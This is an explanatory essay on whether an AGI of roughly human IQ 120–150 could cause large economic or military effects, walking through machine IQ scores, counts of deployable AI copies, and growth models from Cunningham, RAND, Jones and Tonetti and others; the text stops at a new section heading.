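# Whether AGI of moderate ability, around human IQ 120 to 150, would be enough for large economic and military effects

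## What an AI of IQ 120 to 150 would be, and what counts as a large effect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that can do the full range of cognitive work that people do. Moderate AGI, as the term is used here, is about as able as a person with an IQ of 120 to 150, who would be bright to very gifted. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that clearly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Moderate AGI might be enough to cause very fast economic growth or a sudden shift in military power if its owners could copy it and run it fast and cheaply, though many forecasts of these effects assume that superintelligence comes first.

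If moderate AGI would be enough for large economic and military effects, those effects could come before superintelligence, and the figures to follow are the price of running AI, the supply of chips and the range of jobs AI can do. If it would not be enough, anyone who predicts explosive growth or a decisive military advantage also needs to explain how and when AI will get well past human ability.

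### How common such minds already are

An IQ score is based on a person's rank among a large sample of people who took the same test. Test makers fit the sample's results to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About 9 percent of people score 120 or higher, which is 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, and about 1 in 2,300 score 150 or higher, which is 3.33 standard deviations above. In a population of 340 million, roughly that of the United States, about 31 million people would score 120 or higher, including about 146,000 who would score 150 or higher.

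An IQ score ranks people and does not measure how much they produce. A person at 150 is much rarer than a person at 120, but the scale doesn't show whether they get 25 percent more done or ten times more. Only studies of actual work can settle that. Scores near the top of the scale are also less certain, because they depend more on the assumed shape of the curve than on results from people who have been tested. A sample of 2,000 people would contain about one person at 150.

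The United States has tens of millions of people in this IQ range, and its economy still grows at about 2 percent a year. The supply of moderate AGI could grow faster, because a person takes two decades to raise and educate, while another copy of a trained model needs only a computer to run on. Suppose a company ran a million copies at the level of IQ 150. Each could work all 168 hours of the week, where a person works about 40, so even at human speed the copies would put in the hours of 4.2 million people. That is about 29 times the number of Americans at that level, many of whom are children or retired.

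### IQ tests given to machines

Tracking AI, a website that gives IQ tests to language models, uses a public test in the style of Mensa Norway's and an unpublished one whose questions are less likely to have been in the models' training data. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the unpublished test and Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable scored 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). About 1 person in 120 scores 136 or more. If the score is interpreted as a person's would be, GPT-5.6 is in the middle of the 120 to 150 band.

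That reading would be a mistake, mainly because psychologists care about number series and shape puzzles as signs of wider ability. People who do well on them also tend to do well at much else, but a program can solve the puzzles without having those other abilities. *Position* (2025), a paper against using human tests on AI, argues that test makers calibrate these tests on a particular population, and that the tests may not be valid outside it. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe presented a program of about 960 lines that beat the human average on some IQ tests. It worked by recognising a few common question formats, and it could do nothing else.

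A model can also score high because it has seen the questions before. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that training sets are now so large that nobody can rule out an overlap with test material. If there is overlap, a model trained on more data could score higher without being more intelligent. The effect may be large. OpenAI's o3 (2025) scored 136 on the public Mensa test and 116 on the unpublished one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, though the two tests may also differ in difficulty.

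A single IQ score also averages over abilities that differ widely within an AI model. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues gave an IQ test from the 1990s to 18 language models of the GPT-4 generation. The best models scored around 125 on text questions and around 103 on visual ones. In the part that required counting shapes hidden inside a larger pattern, no model got a single answer right. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones are uneven too. So "IQ 120 to 150" is best taken to mean that a system can do what a person of that IQ could do across the range of cognitive jobs, whatever it would score on the test.

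### What AGI means, and where AI stands

Mark Gubrud, who first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper on international security, meant systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that calls for human intelligence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes this wording in its briefing *AGI*, along with several later definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind set out five levels, from "emerging", about equal to an unskilled person, to "superhuman", better than every skilled person. METR reserves the term for an AI that can take over nearly all non-manual work and do it as well as an expert, even on projects that last months, which is close to moderate AGI. Other definitions use economic results, such as $100 billion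 in profits or world growth of 10 percent a year. These don't help answer whether moderate AGI would be enough for large economic effects, because they include such effects in the meaning of AGI.

Definitions built on human psychology avoid this problem. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI in ten domains taken from tests of people, ranging from general knowledge to long-term memory. GPT-5 scored 57 percent overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper distinguishes AGI from "Replacement AI", which would do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. It also warns that the AGI score does not directly predict automation.

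*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes ranking a system against a sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, separately for each of ten faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition. An IQ of 120 is roughly the 91st percentile of people, and 135 is roughly the 99th. Someone with an IQ of 130 does not reach the 98th percentile in everything, and a moderate AGI would not have to either. But none of its faculties could be so weak that it was unable to do whole kinds of work, and Burnell and colleagues think a significant weakness in even one of the ten would probably prevent a system from doing some tasks.

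By December 2026, AI systems were above the band in mathematics but still below it in some ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games without instructions. Yet Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, found that leading models still make mistakes on elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of these questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right on every repeated run and close variant of a question. Most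 of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

People disagree about whether this already amounts to AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor definitions. ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI. Todd, writing about earlier models in *Do we already have AGI?*, answered no because AI was superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost all humans at others. That description still seems right. It also suggests that the first system to count as a moderate AGI will be uneven, with its weakest skills near the level of IQ 120 and its mathematics far beyond that of any person. Evidence about people with an IQ of 130 will describe such a system only roughly.

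### Five things that "capability" can mean

The capability of an AI can mean any of five quantities. Ability is how hard a task one copy of the system can do at all. Breadth is the share of the tasks in an economy, a firm or an army that the system can do, and for a system without a body it depends on how much of the work is physical. The number of copies that can run at once depends on computing power. Speed is how quickly one copy finishes a task, and cost is what its owner pays to have the task done. In the question about moderate AGI, ability is fixed and the other four can vary.

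Some published measures combine ability and speed. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, count speed as a tenth of their AGI score. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and networks, and would measure it separately. Separate measurement suits the present question better, because a system that fixes a software bug in one minute may be no more capable than one that needs six hours, but it is far more useful.

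Systems that are not so far apart in ability can differ enormously in price. According to VentureBeat, AI IQ, a website that converts benchmark results into estimated IQs, placed Anthropic's Opus 4.7 near 132 in May 2026 and a small open model from OpenAI near 107. It put the cost of a standard task at more than $50 for Opus 4.7 and about 20 cents for the OpenAI model. These IQs are as doubtful as any other machine IQ, but the prices differ by a factor of about 250. Price also limits where a system gets used. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe that Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

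Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* guesses that AIs might be several times more productive than equally intelligent people, because of advantages such as not getting tired. A team of AIs would also never have to wait for its one expert, since the team's owner could make copies of that expert. The essay dates from the GPT-4 era, but its argument does not depend on the models of that time. It also gives reasons why extra intelligence or extra copies might achieve little. A crane operator cannot work faster than the crane, a support agent can talk only as fast as the customer, and a million Einsteins on one project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results.

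In practice, ability is not fully separate from the other quantities. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize got 17.5 percent from Astra at a low reasoning-effort setting and 62.7 percent at the maximum setting, with the same software around the model. With other software, which preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next, the best score was 99.9 percent. More time to think and better tools can thus let the same model do harder tasks. Holding ability fixed therefore means fixing the hardest task a copy can do with the time and tools its owner would actually give it.

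*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the psychometric definition of AGI leaves out autonomy, meaning work without a person directing or checking each step. Autonomy depends on trust and law as well as on the machine. If a person must check every result, the number of people available to do so limits how many copies can do useful work.

### What counts as a large effect

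A large military effect means a change in who would win a major campaign, or in the balance between great powers. Better-aimed drones and faster staff work change how units fight, but they count as a large effect only if they let a side win when it would otherwise have lost. An AI could conceivably have a large military effect without being general. Hendrycks and colleagues list "Cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out multi-stage attacks on power grids, financial systems and defence networks, as a separate type that might come before or after AGI.

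A large economic effect here means that yearly growth in a rich country at least doubles, from about 2 percent to 4 percent or more. Growth means the increase in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, after correction for inflation. "Explosive" growth means 20 to 30 percent a year or more. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2 percent growth, in about 18 years at 4 percent, and in less than three years at 30 percent.

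Even the lower threshold is demanding. An AI that raised output by 10 percent evenly over ten years would be a great commercial success, but it would add only about one percentage point to annual growth in those years and nothing afterwards. To keep annual growth at 4 percent instead of 2 for a decade, AI would have to make output about 21 percent higher by the end than it would otherwise have been.

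Economists divide growth into the part that comes from adding more labour and capital and a remainder, the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of the two. The usual formula is:

GDP growth = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × capital growth) + (labour's share of income × labour growth)

If capital earns a third of income and grows by 3 percent, while labour earns two thirds and grows by 0.5 percent, together they contribute about 1.3 points of GDP growth. If GDP grows by 2 percent, the remaining 0.7 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Copies of a moderate AGI that do existing jobs would add to the labour force, while copies that do research could raise TFP by improving the methods that everybody else uses.

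## Growth models that treat AI as many additional workers

The simplest way to model moderate AGI is to count each copy as one more worker. Economists already have formulas for how extra workers affect output, so the main new unknown is the number of copies.

### How many copies the hardware could run

Training an AI model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) used this gap to estimate how many copies of the first human-level AI its developer could run. Adapting figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and that one copy would need 10^14 FLOP per second. With as much computation as the training took, the developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6 percent of the world's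 working-age population. If the copies never stopped, they would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

Karnofsky wrote this before ChatGPT existed, and both of his inputs were guesses about the AI of the 2030s. A tenfold error in either would change the answer tenfold. People still use the argument. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects the computers used to train a model could run "millions of instances of it", each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

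Newer estimates are based on existing chips and models. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, estimates that the company could deploy 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. It estimates that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and divides this by the number of tokens in a day of human work. It counts those tokens in two ways and combines the results. At the speed of human thought, a working day is about 240,000 tokens, but GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do software tasks that take a person eight hours. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain, would give about 100,000 workers on the same hardware.

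A year later the estimates were much higher. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents could run on the hardware made possible by the projected supply of memory chips from 2025 through 2027. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents at a time on the best models. Running nonstop, they would match the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time workers, in a country with about 100 million knowledge workers. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

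These are upper limits on the work the hardware could do, because some of the chips don't exist yet and AI companies also need chips for training and research. If only a fifth of the hardware served customers, the share Li and Bye use to estimate revenue, the best models would supply as many hours of work as 28 to 140 million people. Each agent in this count is a running session of a present-day model, which cannot do most whole jobs. But if a moderate AGI needed about as much hardware per copy as today's agents, 100 million copies by 2030 would be a reasonable guess.

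### A hundred million more workers

That is the number with which the economist Tom Cunningham begins. Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from 2026, imagines 100 million AIs that can each replace a person, and supposes that their number doubles every year. He gets the 100 million by allowing one AI for each H100-equivalent likely to exist in 2030. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a unit of computing power.)

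Both assumptions look cautious. The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year and the capacity to run agents 4.6 times. If the stock kept growing 2.6 times a year, it would pass 100 million in early 2028. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that chip sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023.

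Cunningham then puts the AIs into a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how an economy turns capital and labour into output:

Output = A × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

Here A is TFP, and the exponents are the income shares of capital and labour, as in the growth formula above. Cunningham assumes that all the AIs are in the United States and says this roughly doubles effective labour every year. Cunningham concludes that GDP would rise by a third each year even before capital grows.

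That last step is a mistake. If labour doubles and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or 59 percent. But labour would not double at first, because the AIs would join a human workforce that is not doubling. Suppose there are 170 million human workers, about as many as in the United States. The first 100 million copies raise effective labour from 170 to 270 million and output by 36 percent. In the second year, the next 100 million raise output by only 23 percent, because the workforce is already larger. After that the copies start to outnumber the people, and output grows by 33, 43 and 49 percent in the third, fourth and fifth years. Cunningham's "third" is therefore about right for the first few years, though not for the reason he gives.

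### Why numbers count for more than ability here

Nothing requires that one copy be worth exactly one worker. Let q be the number of average workers that a copy can replace. Effective labour is then:

Effective labour = human workers + (q × copies)

With 170 million workers, 100 million copies and fixed capital, the immediate gain in output depends on q as follows.

| q, the value of one copy in average workers | Effective labour (millions) | Rise in output |
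| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 220 | 19 percent |
| 1 | 270 | 36 percent |
| 2 | 370 | 68 percent |
| 4.2 | 590 | 129 percent |

The value 4.2 is for a copy that is no better than an average worker but never stops working.

The formula depends only on the product of q and the number of copies, so 100 million copies worth two workers each add as much as 200 million copies worth one. If the number of copies doubles every year, a system that is half as productive per copy reaches the same total one year later. A superintelligence that did ten times as much work per copy would reach it only 3.3 years sooner. A model of this kind therefore gives little reason to expect large effects only from superintelligence.

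The model reaches that result by treating every difference between minds as a difference in quantity. It combines speed, working hours and ability into q, so the formula cannot represent a problem that a copy could not solve however long it worked. Assessing the objection that many weaker minds cannot replace a stronger one therefore requires a different kind of model.

Some of Cunningham's critics say that humans are already near the limits of intelligence, and the economist Tyler Cowen points out that IQ is only loosely related to wages. Cunningham replies that his thought experiment increases the quantity of labour, not its quality. He also considers a harder objection, which he used to make himself at OpenAI. Companies can already hire cheap workers over the internet but don't do so on a very large scale, so output might not explode even if the price of online labour fell to zero. He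 answers that online labour is of lower quality, and that many well-paid people do their jobs over the internet. This seems right, but it means that a large number of AI workers is not enough unless q is also reasonably high.

His definition of AGI also requires a system to do every task that any human can do, including tasks that take rare skills, and to do physical tasks through a robot. A moderate AGI would fall short of the best humans at some tasks, and it might have no body. Karnofsky assumed only an AI that could do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do.

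### From a one-time gain to faster growth

If the number of copies stayed at 100 million, output would jump by 36 percent and then growth would mostly return to normal. Growth would stay high only if the number of copies kept rising or the extra output were used to expand the economy's capacity to produce.

The first feedback comes from capital, because a larger economy can invest more. Once machines and buildings have caught up with a 59 percent larger workforce, output is also 59 percent higher, rather than 36 percent. If the number of copies keeps doubling each year, growth approaches 100 percent a year. Cunningham expects this "pretty soon", but it would take years. Suppose the economy starts with capital worth three years of output, invests a quarter of its output, and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year. Growth is then 38 percent in the first year, 57 percent in the fifth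 and 88 percent in the tenth, when there would be 51 billion copies. These rates are all far above the threshold for explosive growth. Real economies would probably grow more slowly, because building factories and power plants quickly is expensive. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that users can run with their own assumptions, includes such adjustment costs.

The second feedback runs through research. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, TFP growth eventually settles at a fixed proportion of the growth in the number of researchers. Cunningham supposes that this number now grows by 5 percent a year and would grow by 100 percent with AI, so TFP growth would be 20 times higher. With compounding, the factor is closer to 15. If TFP grows by 1 percent a year when the number of researchers grows by 5 percent, it would grow by about 15 percent a year when the number doubles annually. This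 assumes that the additional researchers can be used productively. Phil Trammell, in a report summarised in *Economic impact of AI*, argues that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

The two feedbacks can reinforce each other. In today's economy, extra output can be used to add machines but not people, so each new machine has fewer workers to run it and adds less output. If output can also be used to add workers, doubling machines and workers together doubles output. If the additional researchers also find new technology, doubling the inputs more than doubles output, and growth can speed up from year to year.

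Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu base much of their case for explosive growth on this mechanism in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2024). They consider whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now, and examine nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and slow automation. They think most of these would probably not be decisive. Even so, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at only about even, and write that high confidence is unwarranted. Their argument requires AI that can replace people across most kinds of work, but doesn't require it to be smarter than people.

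### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a simulation study from the American research organisation RAND, includes both feedbacks in one model. It compares two versions of the economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people to work and do research but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as an average person, and the economy can add more of them by investing in computing hardware. Each agent counts as 1 to 10 workers, with lower figures for agents that only match people and higher ones for agents that also work around the clock at about twice human speed.

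Across 1,000 runs with different assumptions, growth averages 5.8 percent a year in Agent World and 2.0 percent in Tool World. In his summary, Sytsma describes the Agent World economy as three times larger by 2045, while his detailed results give an average of 3.55 times. A few runs with explosive growth raise that average considerably. The median growth rate in Agent World is 4.6 percent, and after 20 years an economy growing at that rate would be only about 1.7 times as large as one growing at 2 percent. A typical run therefore shows a large economic effect as defined above, but its growth is far from explosive.

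Sytsma's growth rates are much lower than Cunningham's mainly because his agents are often scarce. The economy invests between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP in computing hardware, and the number of agents that a unit of hardware can run varies by a factor of 1,000 between runs. In 2045, some runs have fewer than a tenth as many agents as people, while others have thousands of times more. In about 2 percent of runs, Agent World does slightly worse than Tool World because its agents are few and inefficient.

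Sytsma also tested which assumptions best predict the difference between the two worlds. The number of agents per unit of hardware was the best predictor. The share of GDP invested in hardware and the productivity of agents in research were also important, while an agent's output in ordinary work mattered much less. This ranking partly reflects the ranges he chose, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that numbers count for more than ability. In ordinary production, the number of agents is multiplied by the output of each, so a tenfold change in either has the same effect, but he let the number of agents per unit of hardware vary a hundred times more widely than the output of each agent.

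When AI agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth is barely higher than in Tool World. When they make up more than 90 percent, growth is over 25 percentage points a year higher than in Tool World by 2045. Very fast growth in this model comes from agents taking over nearly all research. Whether a moderate AGI could do that is much less certain than whether it could do a typical office job.

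### The price of a copy

Extra copies add to output only if someone wants to pay for them. An employer who can choose freely will use a copy when its running cost, divided by q (its output relative to a worker's), is below a person's wage. If q is 0.5, the copy has to cost less than half of what a worker earns. A less able system can therefore still be worth using if it is cheap enough.

Present systems are already much cheaper than people for the work they can do. Epoch AI gives the example of a bug that takes a software engineer an hour to fix, at a cost of $50 to $100. GPT-5 could fix it for $1 to $10. The first moderate AGI may well cost much more, but its price would probably fall quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a paper from MIT, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A later study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman,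 listed in *Economic impact of AI*, found that it has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. If a moderate AGI cost $1,000 for an hour's work at first, these rates would bring the price down to $50 in one to two years. However, the rates come from benchmarks, and a model tuned to do well on tests may save less money on real jobs.

The price of the best models could rise. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows by a factor of 3.4 each year, while demand for tokens grows by a factor of about ten. Epoch AI expected the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. For moderate AGI, the price of a fixed level of ability matters more, and this price has been falling. But copies of a moderate AGI would need the same chips as more capable systems. If the more capable systems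 earned more per chip, their owners could outbid everyone else.

Having many more workers for each machine would also push wages down, because an extra hour of work would add less to output. In the ten-year example above, with 51 billion copies and no new technology, an hour of labour ends up worth about a third of its starting value. People who compete directly with the copies could not earn more than that. The copies would have to become cheaper at least as fast, or their owners would stop adding them.

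The models also assume that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that a firm could replace any worker with one copy, or with two if q is 0.5. Sytsma admits that studies of existing AI have found it to be more of a complement, which raises the value of human work instead of replacing it. In that case, he writes, the human workforce would hold back growth in Agent World too. The models also assume that AI can do physical work, which would require robots as well as chips, but none of the estimates of the number of copies includes robots. Cunningham responds to the objection that people would still do some essential tasks by saying that a world with such tasks does not have AGI yet. This is true by his definition, but it doesn't help to predict what a moderate AGI would do.

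### Slow adoption and regulation

New technologies usually take decades to spread, but Cunningham argues that AI could still raise output quickly. The argument assumes that the economy closes only 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a rate that would take 20 years to halve a fixed gap. If potential output doubles every year, it is 32 times its starting level after five years. Closing 3.5 percent of that gap adds more than the original economy's total output, so actual output more than doubles.

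The calculation is correct, but it depends on potential output doubling from the first year. With 170 million people, 100 million copies that double each year, and fixed capital, potential output is only 4.8 times its starting level after five years. By that point, actual output is 27 percent higher than at the start, and growth in the fifth year is about 11 percent. Slow adoption would delay explosive growth by several years, but growth would still pass the threshold for a large effect by about the fourth year.

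The number of copies depends on adoption, because companies buy chips expecting customers to pay for what the chips produce. If customers adopt AI slowly, there is less money for the next doubling of copies. Li and Bye calculate that the hardware shipped through 2027 could bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices, even if only a fifth of it served paying customers. But if revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye see a real possibility that there will be more agents than there is work for. Cunningham's assumption that copies double every year regardless of demand is therefore weaker than the recent growth in chips makes it look.

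Cunningham argues that regulation would have to become far tighter than it is now to hold back such growth, and that the incentive to evade it would be very strong. The first point holds for rules that reduce output by a fixed proportion. If potential output doubles every year, a rule that halves output sets it back by one year. But a law could tie the use of AI to the number of people, for example by requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis or an engineer to sign off every design. The number of doctors and engineers would then limit how much work the copies could do, and further doublings would add little. Whether governments would keep such rules while other countries grew much faster is a political question that can't be settled with a production function.

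## Growth models in which some tasks stay with people

Other growth models assume that AI takes over some tasks while people keep the rest, and they often predict much smaller effects. The tasks people keep can be what economists call weak links, essential tasks that limit total output. For example, a rule that a doctor must approve every diagnosis would create a weak link. The models in the previous section have no weak links, because a copy of the AI can replace any worker.

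### Complementary tasks

A restaurant has one cook and one waiter, who are both busy all evening. If a machine cooks every dish instantly and for free, the restaurant still can't serve more meals, because the waiter can't carry more plates. It can serve twice as many if the cook starts carrying plates too. It might also benefit from free cooking in other ways, for example by serving more elaborate dishes.

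The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the price of one task falls by 1 percent relative to another, people use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is 0, the restaurant needs cooking and carrying in fixed proportions. When σ is between 0 and 1, extra cooking helps a little, but the restaurant still needs both. When σ is above 1, enough cooking could make up for having no waiter.

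The standard formula for producing output from many tasks is:

Output = [sum over all tasks of weight × (task output)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks towards zero as its output grows. In a competitive economy, each task's share of the sum equals its share of total income. Suppose AI makes the tasks that earn a share s of income free and unlimited. Their terms fall to zero, and the sum falls to 1 − s of its old value. If nothing else moves, the outer exponent then gives:

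New output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive this limit. It gives the following values.

| Share of income earned by the tasks that become free (s) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percent | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 50 percent | 1.19 | 2 | 16 |
| 90 percent | 1.8 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 99 percent | 3.2 | 100 | 100 million |

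Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would add about 2 percent to output at σ = 0.5. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones calculates that GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour and this labour made up half of the economy's inputs. That matches the table's entry for σ = 0.2. The largest numbers in the table aren't realistic, because land, energy and minerals would run short long before output rose 10,000-fold.

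The results depend heavily on σ, and economists disagree about its value. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Most studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the value for tasks must be lower, because firms can also respond by automating more tasks. They add that the share of income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing has become vastly cheaper and more plentiful. If σ were above 1, cheaper computing should have raised that share.

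Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, set σ at 0.5 and note that estimates range from below 1 to above 1. If cognitive work earns a third of GDP, as Jones and Tonetti assume, making it free would raise output by 11 percent at σ = 0.2, 19 percent at 0.3 and 50 percent at 0.5. Spread over ten years, only the 50 percent gain would be a large economic effect as defined above, though the 19 percent gain comes close.

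### Why breadth matters more than ability

A numerical example shows how little output rises when AI gets better at tasks it already does. Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI takes over tasks that earn half of all income, doing them ten times as productively as before. Output rises by 82 percent. If the AI became infinitely productive at the same tasks, output would rise by only another 10 percent. If it instead stayed ten times as productive but took over tasks that earn 60 percent of income, output would rise by another 20 percent.

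So in this kind of model, a superintelligence would add little to output by doing the same tasks as a moderate AGI far better, but it would add a lot if it could also do tasks that a moderate AGI could not. The formula doesn't determine how many such tasks there are.

Low forecasts of AI's effect often assume that it will do few tasks. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for only about 5 percent of tasks. Even if AI made these tasks free, output would rise by about 5 percent at σ = 0.5, or half a percentage point a year over ten years. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Acemoglu's estimate may be reasonable for the AI of 2024, but it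 isn't evidence about a moderate AGI, which could by definition do most cognitive tasks.

### When the freed workers move

The limit in the table assumes that the restaurant's cook stays in the kitchen with nothing to do. In a real economy, many people whose work AI took over would look for other work. To see how much this could matter, suppose that people do all tasks at first, that every task is equally important, and that anyone can do any of them. If AI takes over a share s, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers. Output is larger by the same factor:

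(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)) × (1 − s)^(−1) = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, making half of all tasks free now multiplies output by 4 instead of 2. At σ = 0.2, the factor is 2.4 instead of 1.19. The difference is largest when few tasks remain. Jones and Tonetti consider a future in which people always keep 5 percent of tasks. With their σ of 0.3, making the other 95 percent free would multiply output by 3.6 under the first formula, and by 72 if everyone worked on the last 5 percent. Jones and Tonetti give the larger exponent in an appendix, but their examples of free software and free cognitive work use the smaller one.

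The larger exponent overstates the gain, because workers who move also need tools and buildings, and an accountant may be a poor electrician. A more realistic calculation divides GDP into three equal parts, earned by cognitive workers, other workers and capital. Suppose AI does all the cognitive work for free, the cognitive workers become as productive as the people already doing other work, and the stock of machines and buildings stays the same. Output then rises by 48 percent at σ = 0.3 and doubles at σ = 0.5. Spread over ten years, a 48 percent rise would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth, a large economic effect that would require no robots.

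Korinek and colleagues model the years from now to 2030 and include the time people need to find work in a new occupation. In their model, AI can do only cognitive work, and robots do not improve. They describe three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, depending mainly on how many tasks AI does and how widely people use it. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15 percent a year, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. All three scenarios use the same σ of 0.5, so that value is compatible with anything from a hardly noticeable effect to growth not far below the explosive range.

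### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti spend much of their paper asking how much of America's past growth came from using machines for more tasks, rather than from using better machines for the same tasks. In their model, a firm can do each task with people or machines, and it switches to machines when they become cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do.

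To apply the model, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines had done in each decade, which official statistics don't record. They used Deep Research, an AI research tool from OpenAI, to list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one at ten-year intervals. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti also assumed that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first. They combined these estimates and this assumption with official data on output, labour and capital, and concluded that machines' productivity at their tasks rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs.

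They then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved as quickly as they did but had never taken over another task after 1950. At least 87 percent of the TFP growth in American business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the work, but the other two thirds would have held back overall productivity. If this is right, the range of tasks machines could do mattered more than how well they did them in earlier automation too.

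The 87 percent figure is very uncertain, however. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5. A figure above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. The result depends even more on the AI's estimates. If automation was only half as fast as Deep Research reported, the advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. An AI could easily be wrong by that much when estimating how far carmakers had automated painting in 1957. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times. In a talk in February 2026, a month before this version, they had attributed only about half of past growth to automation, according to Balsinde's summary in *Past Automation and Future AI*.

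### Two simulations of the future

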